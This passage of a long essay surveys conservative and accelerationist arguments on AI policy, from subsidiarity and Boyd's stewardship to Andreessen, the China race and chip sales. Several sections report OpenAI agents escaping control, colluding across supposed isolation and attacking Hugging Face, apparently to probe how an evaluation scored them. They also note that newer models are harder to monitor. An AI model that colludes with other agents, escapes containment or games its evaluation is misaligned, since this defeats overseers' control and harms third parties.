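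A conservative can avoid the difficulty in two ways. The first is to build systems that lack one of the three properties, such as a highly capable medical program that takes no action on its own. That may be wise, but it means not building AGI. The second is to build AGI and restrict its use by law or custom, for instance by requiring a human judge even when a machine would decide just as well. Such rules can last, but they put those who follow them at a disadvantage when a competitor drops them, and the essay doesn't propose a way to keep them in place.

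Other conservatives use the same word and run into similar trouble. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the Trump administration, also wants AI to augment labor and not replace it. But his examples of good uses in the Washington Examiner's *AI must serve human flourishing* (2026) are bomb disposal, deep mining, nuclear cleanup and coding, and in each he wants machines to take over the work. Most people would happily give up bomb disposal, but many programmers like their jobs and support families on them. Thayer's real test seems to be whether the work is dangerous or dehumanizing. That is sensible, but it is different from asking whether AI augments or replaces labor, and it is not obvious that coding meets it.

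A second American Mind essay, *How America Can Lead the AI Revolution*, uses the word "augmentation" in nearly the opposite way. It refers to augmentation of the mind, which it says conservatives should avoid "for its own sake". The essay also predicts that people will soon stop filling the jobs of first-year lawyers and young accountants. If that is right, a rule in favor of augmentation would have to keep junior staff in jobs their employers no longer needed them to do, or give them different ones. The essay praises the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for wanting to preserve work but complains that it doesn't explain how.

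### Testing the three principles

Pope Pius XI gave the classic statement of subsidiarity in 1931, writing that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. The smaller bodies include families, parishes, unions and towns, though Americans often reduce the principle to states versus the federal government. Pope Leo XIV applied it to AI in his 2026 encyclical. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, quotes its warning against making communities "passive recipients of decisions made elsewhere".

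Brian Boyd, a moral theologian who advises The New Atlantis, has a more demanding version of the idea. He calls it "Amistics", a word the novelist Neal Stephenson made from "Amish" to describe how a culture chooses which technologies to live with. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis, Boyd objects to the universal "we" used both by Sam Altman, who writes that we should all want to be one team, and by Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to shut AI down. Boyd complains that both ways of talking keep him and his community from considering what they want for themselves.

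His complaint is fair about whether a parish school should use chatbots, but much weaker when the harm crosses boundaries. An Amish county can refuse to own a computer and still lose its hospital to a cyberattack, or its future to a machine built in San Francisco. The American Mind essay addresses this by adding "with coordination", but subsidiarity only helps to decide who should act, not what they should do. The coordination also has to include foreign governments, presumably including China's, which many on the right would resist.

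The second principle assumes that engineers have largely solved the alignment problem. To embed liberty in a system, developers must be able to make it reliably pursue a chosen goal, and the first half of the essay explains why this is hard. The essay mocks the belief that anyone can encode pure reason free of human frailty, then asks developers to encode dignity. Consent of the governed is a further problem because it isn't a feature software can have. People consent to a government by being able to vote it out, and training a model to praise consent would not give anyone a vote on what the model does.

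The three principles can also conflict. American leadership may require building quickly, while the duty to later generations may require leaving something unbuilt. The essay does not rank the principles, so in a close race with China, when these two conflict most sharply, a reader could cite it to support either speed or restraint.

### Boyd's steward and the quasi-living machine

For Boyd, stewardship means having a relationship with the machine itself and having to work out how to behave toward it, rather than looking after civilization on behalf of later generations and limiting the machine for their sake, as in The American Mind. In The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?*, which introduced a three-part essay in spring 2025, he discusses a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that AGI was only a couple of years away. Boyd says that AGI, if it came, would be "in a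 partial but real sense, an artificial form of life".

The final part, The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, describes two ways to get this wrong. One is to dominate the machine. Boyd thinks this would damage the owner but wouldn't wrong even a lifelike robot, because he expects such robots to have no minds. He cites Thomas Jefferson's remark that slaveholders' children learned tyranny by watching it, and he thinks people who command an obedient imitation of a person will lose patience with real people, who are less compliant. An Italian programmer named Andrea, who takes walks and cooks dinner with his chatbot companion, has praised its unwavering loyalty. The company behind the chatbot sells extra messages and pictures for $15.99 a month.

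The other error is worship, which for Boyd mainly means giving a machine the attention that people owe to each other and to God. He thinks society already treats its gadgets this way, and that embodied AI able to persuade and console would make the problem worse.

Boyd rejects outright both lifelike androids and brain implants meant to turn people into cyborgs. He welcomes a robot vacuum with arms that could do the laundry, an electronic book that could tutor a child in any subject, and visual guidance for electricians and nurse practitioners. He compares these uses to domesticating the wolf, which was dangerous when people handled it badly and useful once they had trained it.

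The refusals are clear enough for a legislature to write down. But they depend on whether a machine resembles a person or joins itself to one, not on how much power it has. They would allow a faceless program that could shut down an electricity grid. The wolf comparison has a similar gap, because early humans could outthink wolves and had thousands of years to breed the tamer ones.

Gregory Conti, an editor at large at Compact, suspects that the damage starts long before androids. In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, which the magazine published in July 2026, he argues that conversational machines have already changed humanity's place in the cosmos by undermining its status as the only bearer of language. On that view, Boyd's electronic tutor would be a large part of the problem if it talked, even if it looked nothing like a person.

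### Realism, the golden mean and a council

The American Conservative's case for "AI realism" concerns who is accountable for AI much more than what AI is. It warns that AI is becoming a layer between citizens and reality that determines what they read and which claims look credible. Its proposed remedies mostly concern government. Automated systems should not replace accountable officials where law, liberty, life or livelihood is at stake. Outsiders should be able to audit AI that exercises public power. An agency that uses a private company's model should be able to switch to another.

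The last demand came out of a dispute over military use. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk. The author faults both sides, arguing that a private vendor should not have a veto over an elected government and that the government should not use its buying power to erase ethical limits. Being able to replace the model helps with the first problem, because an agency would no longer depend on a single company. It does not help with the second, because the agency could easily switch to a vendor with fewer scruples.

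These are much more definite than the American Mind's principles, and an inspector could check whether an agency follows them. They would be worth having even if AI never improved again, but they offer less for dealing with AGI. The author wants citizens to remain "capable of saying no" to AI, yet tells conservatives not to ask whether AI can be stopped. Presumably the author means that a town can refuse a data center while the country cannot refuse the technology. That view is coherent, but it gives up on national refusal, which would matter most if the fears about superintelligence were right.

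Swanson and Richards call the middle ground they favor the "Golden Mean". They say their purpose is to describe the landscape, and they warn policymakers against acting first and asking questions later, but they do take some positions. They oppose a pause because of competition with China, and they fear that conflicting state laws would destroy America's advantage. They want to empower parents and protect children, but mostly don't say how. They also admit that conservatives poorly anticipated the harm globalization would do to some workers and towns. That admission is hard to reconcile with their advice to wait, because waiting was part of the problem.

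The phrase "golden mean" comes from Aristotle's ethics, where the mean is the right response to the circumstances and can lie close to one extreme. He also said that some acts, such as murder, have no right amount. Whether an AI system might kill everyone is a question of fact, and disagreement between two groups doesn't make a middle answer more likely to be true. The wise policy may be nearly as strict as the effective altruists want if the danger is real, or nearly as permissive as the accelerationists want if it is imaginary. Swanson and Richards give general reasons for trusting human ingenuity, but finding the mean requires an estimate of the risk, and they don't give one.

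The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research institute in Washington, has taken a more philosophical approach with its Council on AI Ethics. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* compares it to George W. Bush's bioethics council, because social and religious conservatives make up most of both. According to Compact, the new council's founding document puts practical issues aside. One argument for this is that conservatives who disagree about China and chip exports might still agree about what a person is, and that agreement could outlast any particular bill. But Bush's council advised a president who had decisions to make about stem-cell research, while a private council has to find its own audience. The politics have also reversed. Liberals distrusted Bush's council as a religious obstacle to science, and Barack Obama disbanded it. Compact observes that figures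 on the left are now more likely to ask for a moratorium on AI, while a Republican administration mostly leaves development unrestricted.

### Designing AI for people who will go on disagreeing

A few writers on alignment have tried to apply conservative ideas to AI design. They start by criticizing Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and had grown up more closely together. They think this assumes that human values would then converge. A conservative, they argue, should expect people to go on disagreeing, and should want AI that preserves the boundaries, norms and differences of status that let them live together anyway. On this view, an AI that removed the differences between a monastery and a nightclub would be misaligned even if it made everyone happier.

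Defenders of Yudkowsky's proposal have a good answer to part of this objection. The proposal predicts that many disagreements would disappear, but it doesn't depend on that prediction. If people's considered wishes agreed only in part, the AI would help with the part they shared, and if they didn't agree at all, it would stop and report an error. The remaining difference is mostly that Yudkowsky's AI would leave the disagreements alone, while the conservative one would have to protect the customs that have grown up around them.

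The more serious objection is practical. The customs that keep a monastery and a nightclub apart developed among people of similar abilities, and nobody has shown that they would survive the arrival of machines far more capable than people. Proponents reply that they are describing a goal and don't yet have a design. The goal does improve on the American Mind's second principle, because engineers would not have to agree on what liberty and dignity mean before they began. They would still need to solve the alignment problem in the narrow sense, since an AI built to respect boundaries must do so reliably.

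This work is easy to confuse with an earlier effort to win Republican support for alignment. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes that effort, in which researchers spent months pitching the subject to Republican lawmakers in case Trump won the 2024 election. They wanted to change how alignment was presented, not how AI was designed. The piece also reports that more than 98 percent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers they surveyed did not identify as conservative, which may help explain why conservative designs are so rare.

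### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test because OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyber risk, the top level of its own scale. Roughly, the rating is for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 but kept its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers. What follows is an inference from the American Mind's three principles, not a position its author has taken.

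Under subsidiarity, the smallest body that can do a job should do it. A town or a state can't protect its water utility from an attack that starts in another country, so the decision has to be made at a higher level. It is less clear whether OpenAI or Washington should make it. A company is a smaller body than a government, and OpenAI knows the model best. But OpenAI also profits from the release, and most of the people who would suffer from an attack are not its customers. Since OpenAI can't fairly judge a risk that it imposes on others, the better reading of subsidiarity is that the federal government should make the final decision. Utilities and hospitals would still repair their own systems, which they could do best if they had access to the model before attackers did.

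The principle of American leadership also favors giving defenders a head start. It counts against publishing the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy, because foreign intelligence services could then use the model freely. Someone mainly worried about China might want a wider release so that American companies would benefit sooner. The author would presumably answer that winning is not enough and that the governed must consent, which again suggests that an accountable public body should approve the decision.

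The duty to later generations depends on what people can undo. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall published weights. So this principle would forbid publication and permit supervised access, provided that OpenAI could cut off that access. Anyone who wanted to use the author's concession about capabilities that "could escape our control" would have to raise it before training. By the time a company debates a release, the capability exists. Someone could steal it, and the model itself might get out, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach.

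Together, the principles support something close to the release that OpenAI chose. The disagreement is mainly over who should have made that choice, and whether anyone outside the company should have had a say before training began. This result is more specific than a reader would expect from the essay's language. Reaching it also required several judgments that the principles don't supply, such as treating OpenAI as an interested party. A reader who made those judgments differently could support a full commercial release.

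### Does the middle position forbid anything?

That flexibility gives critics their strongest objection. If stewardship can support a restricted release or a full one, depending on who applies it, then it may not rule out anything specific. Almost everyone in this debate claims to stand between two foolish extremes. Even Compact's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.*, despite its uncompromising title, dismisses both "blithe techno-utopianism" and "crude anti-modernism". A position defined by its distance from two extremes also shifts when the extremes do. A few years ago, most Republicans would have found a call for federal approval of new models radical, but more than 60 Trump allies have now signed one.

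Thayer (2026) offers a partial answer in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*, which argues that a developer owes users moral discernment as an "affirmative duty of the builder". Trustees have similar duties, which courts can enforce because beneficiaries can sue. Users could sue too if a law spelled out what developers owed them. But the American Mind's steward also acts for people not yet born, who can't sue.

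The best reply comes from Brad Littlejohn's *Society Is Not Software*, an essay published after the midterms. Littlejohn recalls a senior government adviser who told him that the conservative approach was to let AI spread, watch for problems, and then legislate against each one. The adviser saw this as humility. Littlejohn thinks the adviser was treating society as a program that someone can patch. He cites Richard Hooker, the Elizabethan theologian, who told the Puritans that anyone trying to replace an established order is the plaintiff and bears the burden of proof. Burke placed the burden on the same side because institutions are much easier to break than to repair.

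This answers the objection better than a longer list of banned products would, because a burden of proof settles what happens when nobody knows whether a system is safe, as is usual with a new frontier model. The company goes ahead under the adviser's rule but waits under Littlejohn's, so a position that includes Littlejohn's rule does forbid something. The administration has leaned toward the adviser's rule. In May 2026 Trump called off an order that would have set up only a voluntary system for showing powerful models to the government before release, because he didn't want to weaken America's advantage.

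Littlejohn's rule needs a standard of proof, but he doesn't supply one. Engineers can test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, but nobody can prove in advance that society will cope with a machine that talks. Printing might have failed that test. He partly avoids the problem by asking for time instead of certainty. He quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who observed that people can often slow a change they can't prevent, and that the pace may matter as much as the direction. Schools, courts and families need years to adjust, so by this argument slower development would be worthwhile even if engineers solved the alignment problem.

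The rule would also have to cover models that are never released. Persona, the magazine that published Littlejohn's essay, introduced it with an Axios report that many AI company employees no longer believed their unreleased models could be "safely released". A company could comply with a rule about releases by keeping such a model to itself, and still use it to design the next one. Littlejohn wants to slow development as well as deployment, but he concedes that anyone who simply stands in front of the AI race and yells "Stop" will get run over. None of the specific refusals conservatives have made so far, such as Boyd's on androids or the realists' on automated officials, would prevent a company from training an AGI. The closest is the remark in the American Mind that people might leave some capabilities unbuilt, but its author does not say who would decide that or what evidence would be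 enough.

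## The argument for building faster

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to discuss the opportunities of AI, not its safety. He said that building would win the future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not. He promised growth that would benefit workers, warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, and rejected ideological bias in AI. He also advised his audience to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules.

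Vance combined several arguments that are easier to judge separately. Accelerationists on the right say that AI will bring growth and cures, that China will win if America slows down, that regulators can't be trusted, and that catastrophe is unlikely. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. Whichever they make, accelerationists place the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a new system, which is the reverse of Littlejohn's rule.

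### Growth and cures

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-wrote the first widely used web browser, gave the best-known statement of the case from growth in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Oldenburg and Papyshev pick out its main steps in *The Stories We Govern By*. "Everything good is downstream of growth," Andreessen writes, and growth can come from more people, more resources or better technology. He argues that lasting growth has to come from technology because populations are shrinking and resources are finite. He thinks AI matters more than other inventions because it helps people solve problems, including how to invent other things. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claim that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

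Andreessen concludes that slowing AI kills people. He defended this claim on James Pethokoukis' podcast, in an episode transcribed as *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. Pethokoukis had just published *The Conservative Futurist*, which argues that America became timid about technology around 1970 and has grown more slowly since. Andreessen borrowed a distinction from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist, between the effects of a policy that people see and those they don't. Everyone sees an accident at a nuclear plant, but not the deaths from smoke in homes that still burn wood because modern energy never reached them. Andreessen argued that a patient who dies because a cure came ten years late is just as dead as someone who was shot.

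The reasoning is sound, though limited, and regulators do tend to neglect the people harmed by delays. But his main historical example is weaker than he suggests. He blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for blocking the thousand plants that President Nixon wanted. American utilities began canceling reactors in the mid-1970s partly because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. Regulation was only one of the reasons costs rose.

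He also compares televisions, which keep getting cheaper, with college, which keeps getting more expensive, and attributes the difference to where society has allowed innovation. Economists have another explanation. A teacher can't teach many more students than she could in 1970, but her school has to raise her pay to compete with employers whose workers produce far more than they used to. Tuition would therefore rise even without regulation. This is a decent reason to develop AI tutors, but it gives little reason to oppose rules for AI.

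The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that delay would cause deaths to the conclusion that AI shouldn't be delayed. Suppose that holding back advanced AI for a year would lead to ten million deaths, and that human extinction would kill the eight billion people now living. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Nobody knows how many people would die because of a delay or how much it would reduce the risk, if at all. But Andreessen can't settle the matter by counting only the patients who would die waiting for treatments. A rule could also restrict the most general systems without holding up a program that designs drugs. And someone can expect great medical progress from AI without opposing regulation. Dario Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, according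 to Compact, yet he opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws as "far too blunt an instrument."

When Pethokoukis raised the charge that he is a utopian, Andreessen answered that he holds what Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision, in which people are flawed and improvement comes through small changes. He said that technologists and the technologies they build are deeply flawed. This is nearly the premise behind "original sin in silicon," and traditionalists opposed to the tech right also claim Sowell's phrase. They conclude that flawed people should limit their machines in advance, while Andreessen concludes that no flawed official should have the power to decide which machines may exist.

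But his modesty is hard to reconcile with the manifesto. Fortune (2023) quotes its hope for "an intelligence takeoff that will expand our capabilities to unimagined heights" and for physical goods as cheap as pencils. A takeoff is a large change, and people might be unable to reverse a bad one, which is also a problem for Postrel's trial and error.

### Winning against China

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan held that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. It called for fewer rules, faster permits for data centers, and exports of American AI to allies. It was less purely accelerationist than its title suggests, because it also called for testing frontier models for national-security risks and for research into how models work.

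The argument for building faster starts from two premises, that AI will largely decide which country is strongest and that China will not slow down if America does. It concludes that American restraint would give up the lead without making anyone safer. Vance used the second premise in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, when he asked whether an American pause would leave everyone at the mercy of Chinese AI. Andreessen had already written that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk AI posed, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

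This is a strong argument against a one-sided pause, because anyone who fears superintelligence should also fear that a government with no free press or independent courts will build it first. It is a much weaker argument against ordinary rules. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute noted that observers used to put China's best models about seven months behind America's. On that figure, a month of safety testing would use up about a seventh of the lead, which may or may not be worthwhile but would still leave America ahead.

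Mahmood also described how Chinese developers use distillation: they open accounts on leading American models and train their own models on the answers. If Chinese companies can copy much of what American companies release, faster releases help both countries, and better security might protect the American lead more than deregulation would.

The argument for racing depends heavily on what each government would do if it believed the other would stop. If both would rather cheat and get ahead, an agreement will fail and racing makes sense. If both fear losing control of AGI, each might prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and the main obstacle would be checking compliance. American accelerationists mostly assume that both would cheat. They may be right about Beijing, but the speed of China's progress can't prove what its government intends.

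Some of the people who promote the race also profit from it. Alexandr Wang attended Trump's inauguration and the next day took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "America Must Win the AI War." At the time, he ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and the military. His financial interest is a reason to want evidence about China from people who don't share it, though it doesn't make him wrong.

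Robert Bellafiore raises a more conservative worry in *Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins* (The New Atlantis, 2025). He begins with the English novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 proposed destroying every machine before machines enslaved mankind. When Butler later imagined a people who had destroyed their machines, he put them in a remote valley, because anywhere else a less scrupulous neighbor would have conquered them. Bellafiore accepts that advocates of new technology have good reason to warn about China. But he worries that America might win only by adopting technologies that make it more like China, and might lose its independence if it refuses them.

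The dilemma is real for surveillance, because the tools that would help America compete are the ones that make China's government frightening. It is less convincing in many other areas. America can probably keep ahead in drones without offering teenagers AI girlfriends. An accelerationist could fairly reply that consumer products pay for frontier models, but businesses that buy coding tools bring in money too.

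### Selling chips to the rival

The dispute over selling advanced chips to China cuts across the right's usual camps on AI, according to The American Conservative, and divides the techno-optimists. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue.

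Sacks defended selling chips to China as a way to keep the world dependent on American technology. If Nvidia can't sell there, he argued, Huawei will, and will use the profits to build better chips to sell to everyone else. Leicht's distinction between economic and diplomatic victory explains why Sacks saw this as winning. The argument against the sales is that America would be selling China the computing power it most lacks. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the Washington Examiner that compute is the single most important input to the race.

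Sacks's argument works only if Chinese buyers stay dependent on American chips, and Beijing has shown that it doesn't want them to. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 soon after Washington allowed its sale. A government determined to have its own chip industry can use American chips while it needs them and drop them later. The critics' position has a drawback too, because a complete ban would give Huawei a huge protected market.

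Companies that want to build AI quickly can still disagree about policy. In late 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and Trump ally, sponsored a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia, which sells the chips, lobbied against it. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and still don't have enough, supported it.

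### Distrust of regulators

Many accelerationists would oppose strict AI rules even if China did not exist. They accuse their opponents of safetyism, or treating risk avoidance as the highest aim of policy. Andreessen especially objects to the precautionary principle, the idea that nobody should introduce a technology until they have proved it harmless. He told Pethokoukis that it is a "universal solvent" against anything new, because someone can always think of a harm. Littlejohn's rule is open to the same objection because it has no standard of proof.

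Andreessen also distrusts the people who call for AI rules. He borrows an old story from economists about Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was evil and bootleggers supported because it removed their legal competition. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely expect AI to bring doom, and the bootleggers are a few large companies that want rules too expensive for any start-up to follow. He thinks the companies are using the believers to hide their own motives.

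Regulation often does protect established firms, so legislators should check who can afford to comply. But a warning can be true even if the people giving it would benefit from regulation. Opponents of regulation can have a financial interest too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so it stands to gain if the rules are never adopted, and it has helped fund a super PAC that supports its views.

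Conservatives are also distrustful because they fear that whoever controls AI will use it to control opinion. Andreessen warned in June 2023 against letting the "thought police" suppress AI, and Fortune (2023) connected this to conservative commentators' complaints that ChatGPT's restrictions reflected left-wing ideology. Elon Musk objected to training AI to be "woke." In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, which many conservatives saw as proof of such ideology in AI. Trump later ordered federal agencies to buy only models free of it.

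The fear is reasonable, but Google was responsible for Gemini's pictures, not regulators. Without government regulation, companies could build in whatever opinions they liked, and their owners' opinions can be just as much of a problem. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler after his company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Competition among models would help, because users could leave one they thought was slanted. Trump's order goes further by having officials judge which answers are neutral, and a Democratic administration could use the same power for its own idea of neutrality.

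Andreessen says his distrust grew in May 2024, when he met Biden administration officials in Washington. By his account, they told him not to bother funding AI start-ups because the government would allow only two or three companies and would control them. He says they added that the government had once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same with the mathematics of AI.

The administration's published policy looked different from what Andreessen described. Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but not to get a license. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government planning to confine AI to two or three firms would have had little reason to recommend this. Officials may say things in private that they would never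 publish, though Andreessen's account comes from one side of the meetings.

Andreessen's account also calls for caution because he had already predicted, in his conversation with Pethokoukis several months before the meetings, rules under which only "two or three or four companies" could survive. He may have heard exactly what he describes, or he may have heard a vaguer remark about large, closely supervised developers and interpreted it as what he expected to hear.

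The Heritage Foundation paper goes further than Andreessen, claiming that worries about safety "nearly ground AI to a halt" under Biden, though OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and its first reasoning model in 2024, and its competitors kept pace. Peter Thiel, another prominent investor, has gone furthest, warning in lectures that fear of catastrophe could lead to a world government under the Antichrist.

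### Doubt about catastrophe

Accelerationists give two different reasons for not worrying that AI will destroy us. Some doubt that superintelligence is near. Others expect it, or at least don't rule it out, but think good AI will keep bad AI under control. Trump relied on neither reason when he dismissed the danger as a hoax in September 2026.

Sacks gave the most specific version of the doubt in August 2025. He wrote that the best models from several companies had ended up with similar abilities, whereas the pessimists had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. He saw the close competition as near the best possible outcome, because the companies would check one another.

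His observation was accurate, but doubts about how powerful AI will become tend to weaken the other arguments for speed. A useful but fairly ordinary technology probably won't cure most diseases or determine who rules the century, and if AI will do those things, it is powerful enough that people should worry about losing control of it. An accelerationist could avoid this conflict by arguing that AI will be very powerful and still easy to control. That is an engineering claim, and some evidence on it emerged in 2026.

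The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July weren't superintelligent, and OpenAI wasn't far ahead of its rivals. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Andreessen had told Pethokoukis that "technology is a tool" and "we are in charge of the tool," but these agents are hard to describe that way.

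The incident does not show that AI is about to kill anyone. People noticed the attack and stopped it, which somewhat supports the accelerationists' hope that people can, in the Heritage Foundation paper's phrase, "combat dangerous AI with good AI." But the victim, Hugging Face, noticed before the developer did. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until July 20.

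Good AI can check bad AI only if it is about as capable and doesn't share the same faults. In the Hugging Face case, many agents that might have checked each other cooperated instead. Defense also has to be feasible. It often is in computer security, where a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw before anyone attacks. Defense is harder against a disease, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute while the infection spreads.

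A better version of this position relies on several safeguards instead of one machine. Dean Ball set it out in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. To prevent an AI-assisted biological attack, he proposed that AI companies monitor how people use their models, DNA synthesis laboratories screen their orders, health agencies watch for new pathogens, and manufacturers prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Officials never find a perfect solution, he said, only "a series of 95% solutions." Four independent safeguards that each stopped 95 percent of attacks would let through about one attack in 160,000. But the safeguards may not be independent, because an AI system capable of helping an attacker past one might well help with the others. In that case, far more attacks would get through.

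### Dean Ball's narrower case

Nicastro calls Ball probably the most eloquent spokesman for the techno-optimists, and Ball was the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan during five months in the White House, according to 80,000 Hours. But he accepts much less of the case for speed than this suggests. He told Wiblin that there was an 80 to 90 percent chance of some form of superintelligence within 20 years. He doubted that it would take over suddenly, since machines need factories, power and equipment that take decades to replace. He also expected a power-seeking AI to grow rich by being useful, more like a successful corporation than an invading army. Such an AI could still leave people with little say over their own affairs.

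Ball argues for waiting because early rules tend to stay, and the interest groups that form around them resist change. A law that regulated models by the computing power used to train them could soon miss the dangerous ones. A law that discouraged open models might strengthen the companies whose power he fears. So he opposed a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on the makers of large models. A year later, impressed by new reasoning models, he supported its successor, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He thinks transparency is useful in almost any future.

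This is the most persuasive form of the argument against regulators because it gives reasons to avoid specific rules. But habits and interest groups also form around unregulated technologies. By the time legislators understand how children use chatbots, a generation may have grown up with them and an industry will be defending its revenue.

Ball moved further in 2026. In June he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, with a role in both its public policy and its internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). In August, soon after the Hugging Face incident, he wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that the largest long-run danger was concentrated power. He argued that rulers have always needed soldiers to obey and workers to pay taxes, but if machines do the fighting and data centers supply the revenue,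 a government might not need its people's consent. He also rejected the idea that spreading AI widely "solves all problems," which many accelerationists come close to believing.

The next month Ball rejected the metaphor in the title of his own plan, *Winning the Race*. "I never liked it," he said in Berruezo's *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (2026). He had signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking governments to work out how they could slow AI development if they needed to. He explained that newer models are harder to monitor because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that the industry might slow its advances for six to twelve months while researchers worked on the problem. He worried that the power to slow AI could turn into a "hugely tyrannical power grab," so he wanted governments to design it very carefully.

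Ball now works for OpenAI, which strict rules might protect from smaller competitors, so Andreessen's suspicion of bootleggers applies to him too. In *That Untravell'd World*, the Hyperdimensional post announcing the move, he promised that OpenAI would have no say over what he published in the newsletter, though he expected few sharp disagreements with its leaders. His record is a better defense, since he backed SB 53 before he took the job and says he had publicly criticized the race metaphor after leaving the White House. He came to support being able to slow down more recently, after OpenAI's agents had escaped its control.

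### Who claims to be conservative

Andreessen doesn't present his case as conservative. His manifesto describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one. Tech Policy Press calls that claim "ludicrous" because techno-optimism has always favored leaving the future to entrepreneurs. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he had tried not to sound overtly right-wing and that Clinton-era Democrats would have been comfortable with most of the manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace accelerationism to Silicon Valley's libertarian ethos, and Andreessen's trust in markets and dislike of regulators fit that description well.

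Pethokoukis calls himself a conservative, including in the title of his book. His *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026) strongly disputes Gregory Conti's argument in Compact that conservatives should oppose advances in AI. It describes Compact as a postliberal magazine and quotes a libertarian writer who calls the magazine part of an "illiberal front." In Pethokoukis' view, then, it is Conti who has departed from the American conservative tradition of free enterprise. Conti could answer that markets were only ever one part of American conservatism.

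Ball calls himself a classical liberal, but when he introduced his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he promised that his work would be "conservative at its core." He meant that he wanted to preserve private property, free speech and limited government while much else changed. He made a more traditional argument at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. In those remarks, which appear in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coming in for a Landing* (2025), he described the family as the most forward-looking institution, since nobody would raise a child without believing that the future had something to offer. A social conservative could agree and still ask whether AGI would leave that child anything to do. Ball himself is unsure, and told Berruezo that he found it very hard to imagine his eight-month-old son's life at 20.

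Vance speaks as a conservative, and in Paris he tied growth to the interests of workers. Sacks's case for selling chips is closer to ordinary industrial policy, because it is about market share for American companies and does not depend on a view of family, faith or limited government. More conservatives would recognize the China argument as their own than any of the others, though Democrats who want to stay ahead of Beijing also make it.

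None of this gives religious conservatives or populists much reason to trust the people who want to build AI faster. In September 2025, Ball told Wiblin that the movement to pause AI might find its natural home on the populist right, among people who already distrusted large technology companies.

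## The arguments for stopping or refusing

Conservatives who want to stop AI, or to keep some of it out of their lives, are often called Luddites. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and they were more selective about which machines they broke than the insult implies.

### What the Luddites wanted

The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, among knitters who made stockings on hand-worked frames. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from sheets of cloth, hired workers without an apprenticeship, and paid less than the customary rate. They did not object to the frames themselves, which knitters had used for two centuries. They sent threatening letters in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, then broke the frames of employers who ignored them, often leaving neighboring shops alone. The croppers of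 Yorkshire, who trimmed woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, had more reason to hate the machine itself, because a shearing frame could do the work of several men.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Both groups also appealed to Parliament. The croppers asked it to enforce old laws against finishing machines, but in 1809 it repealed those laws. The knitters backed a bill against shoddy goods and underpayment, which the House of Lords rejected in 1812. That year Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and Luddites murdered a Yorkshire mill owner. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

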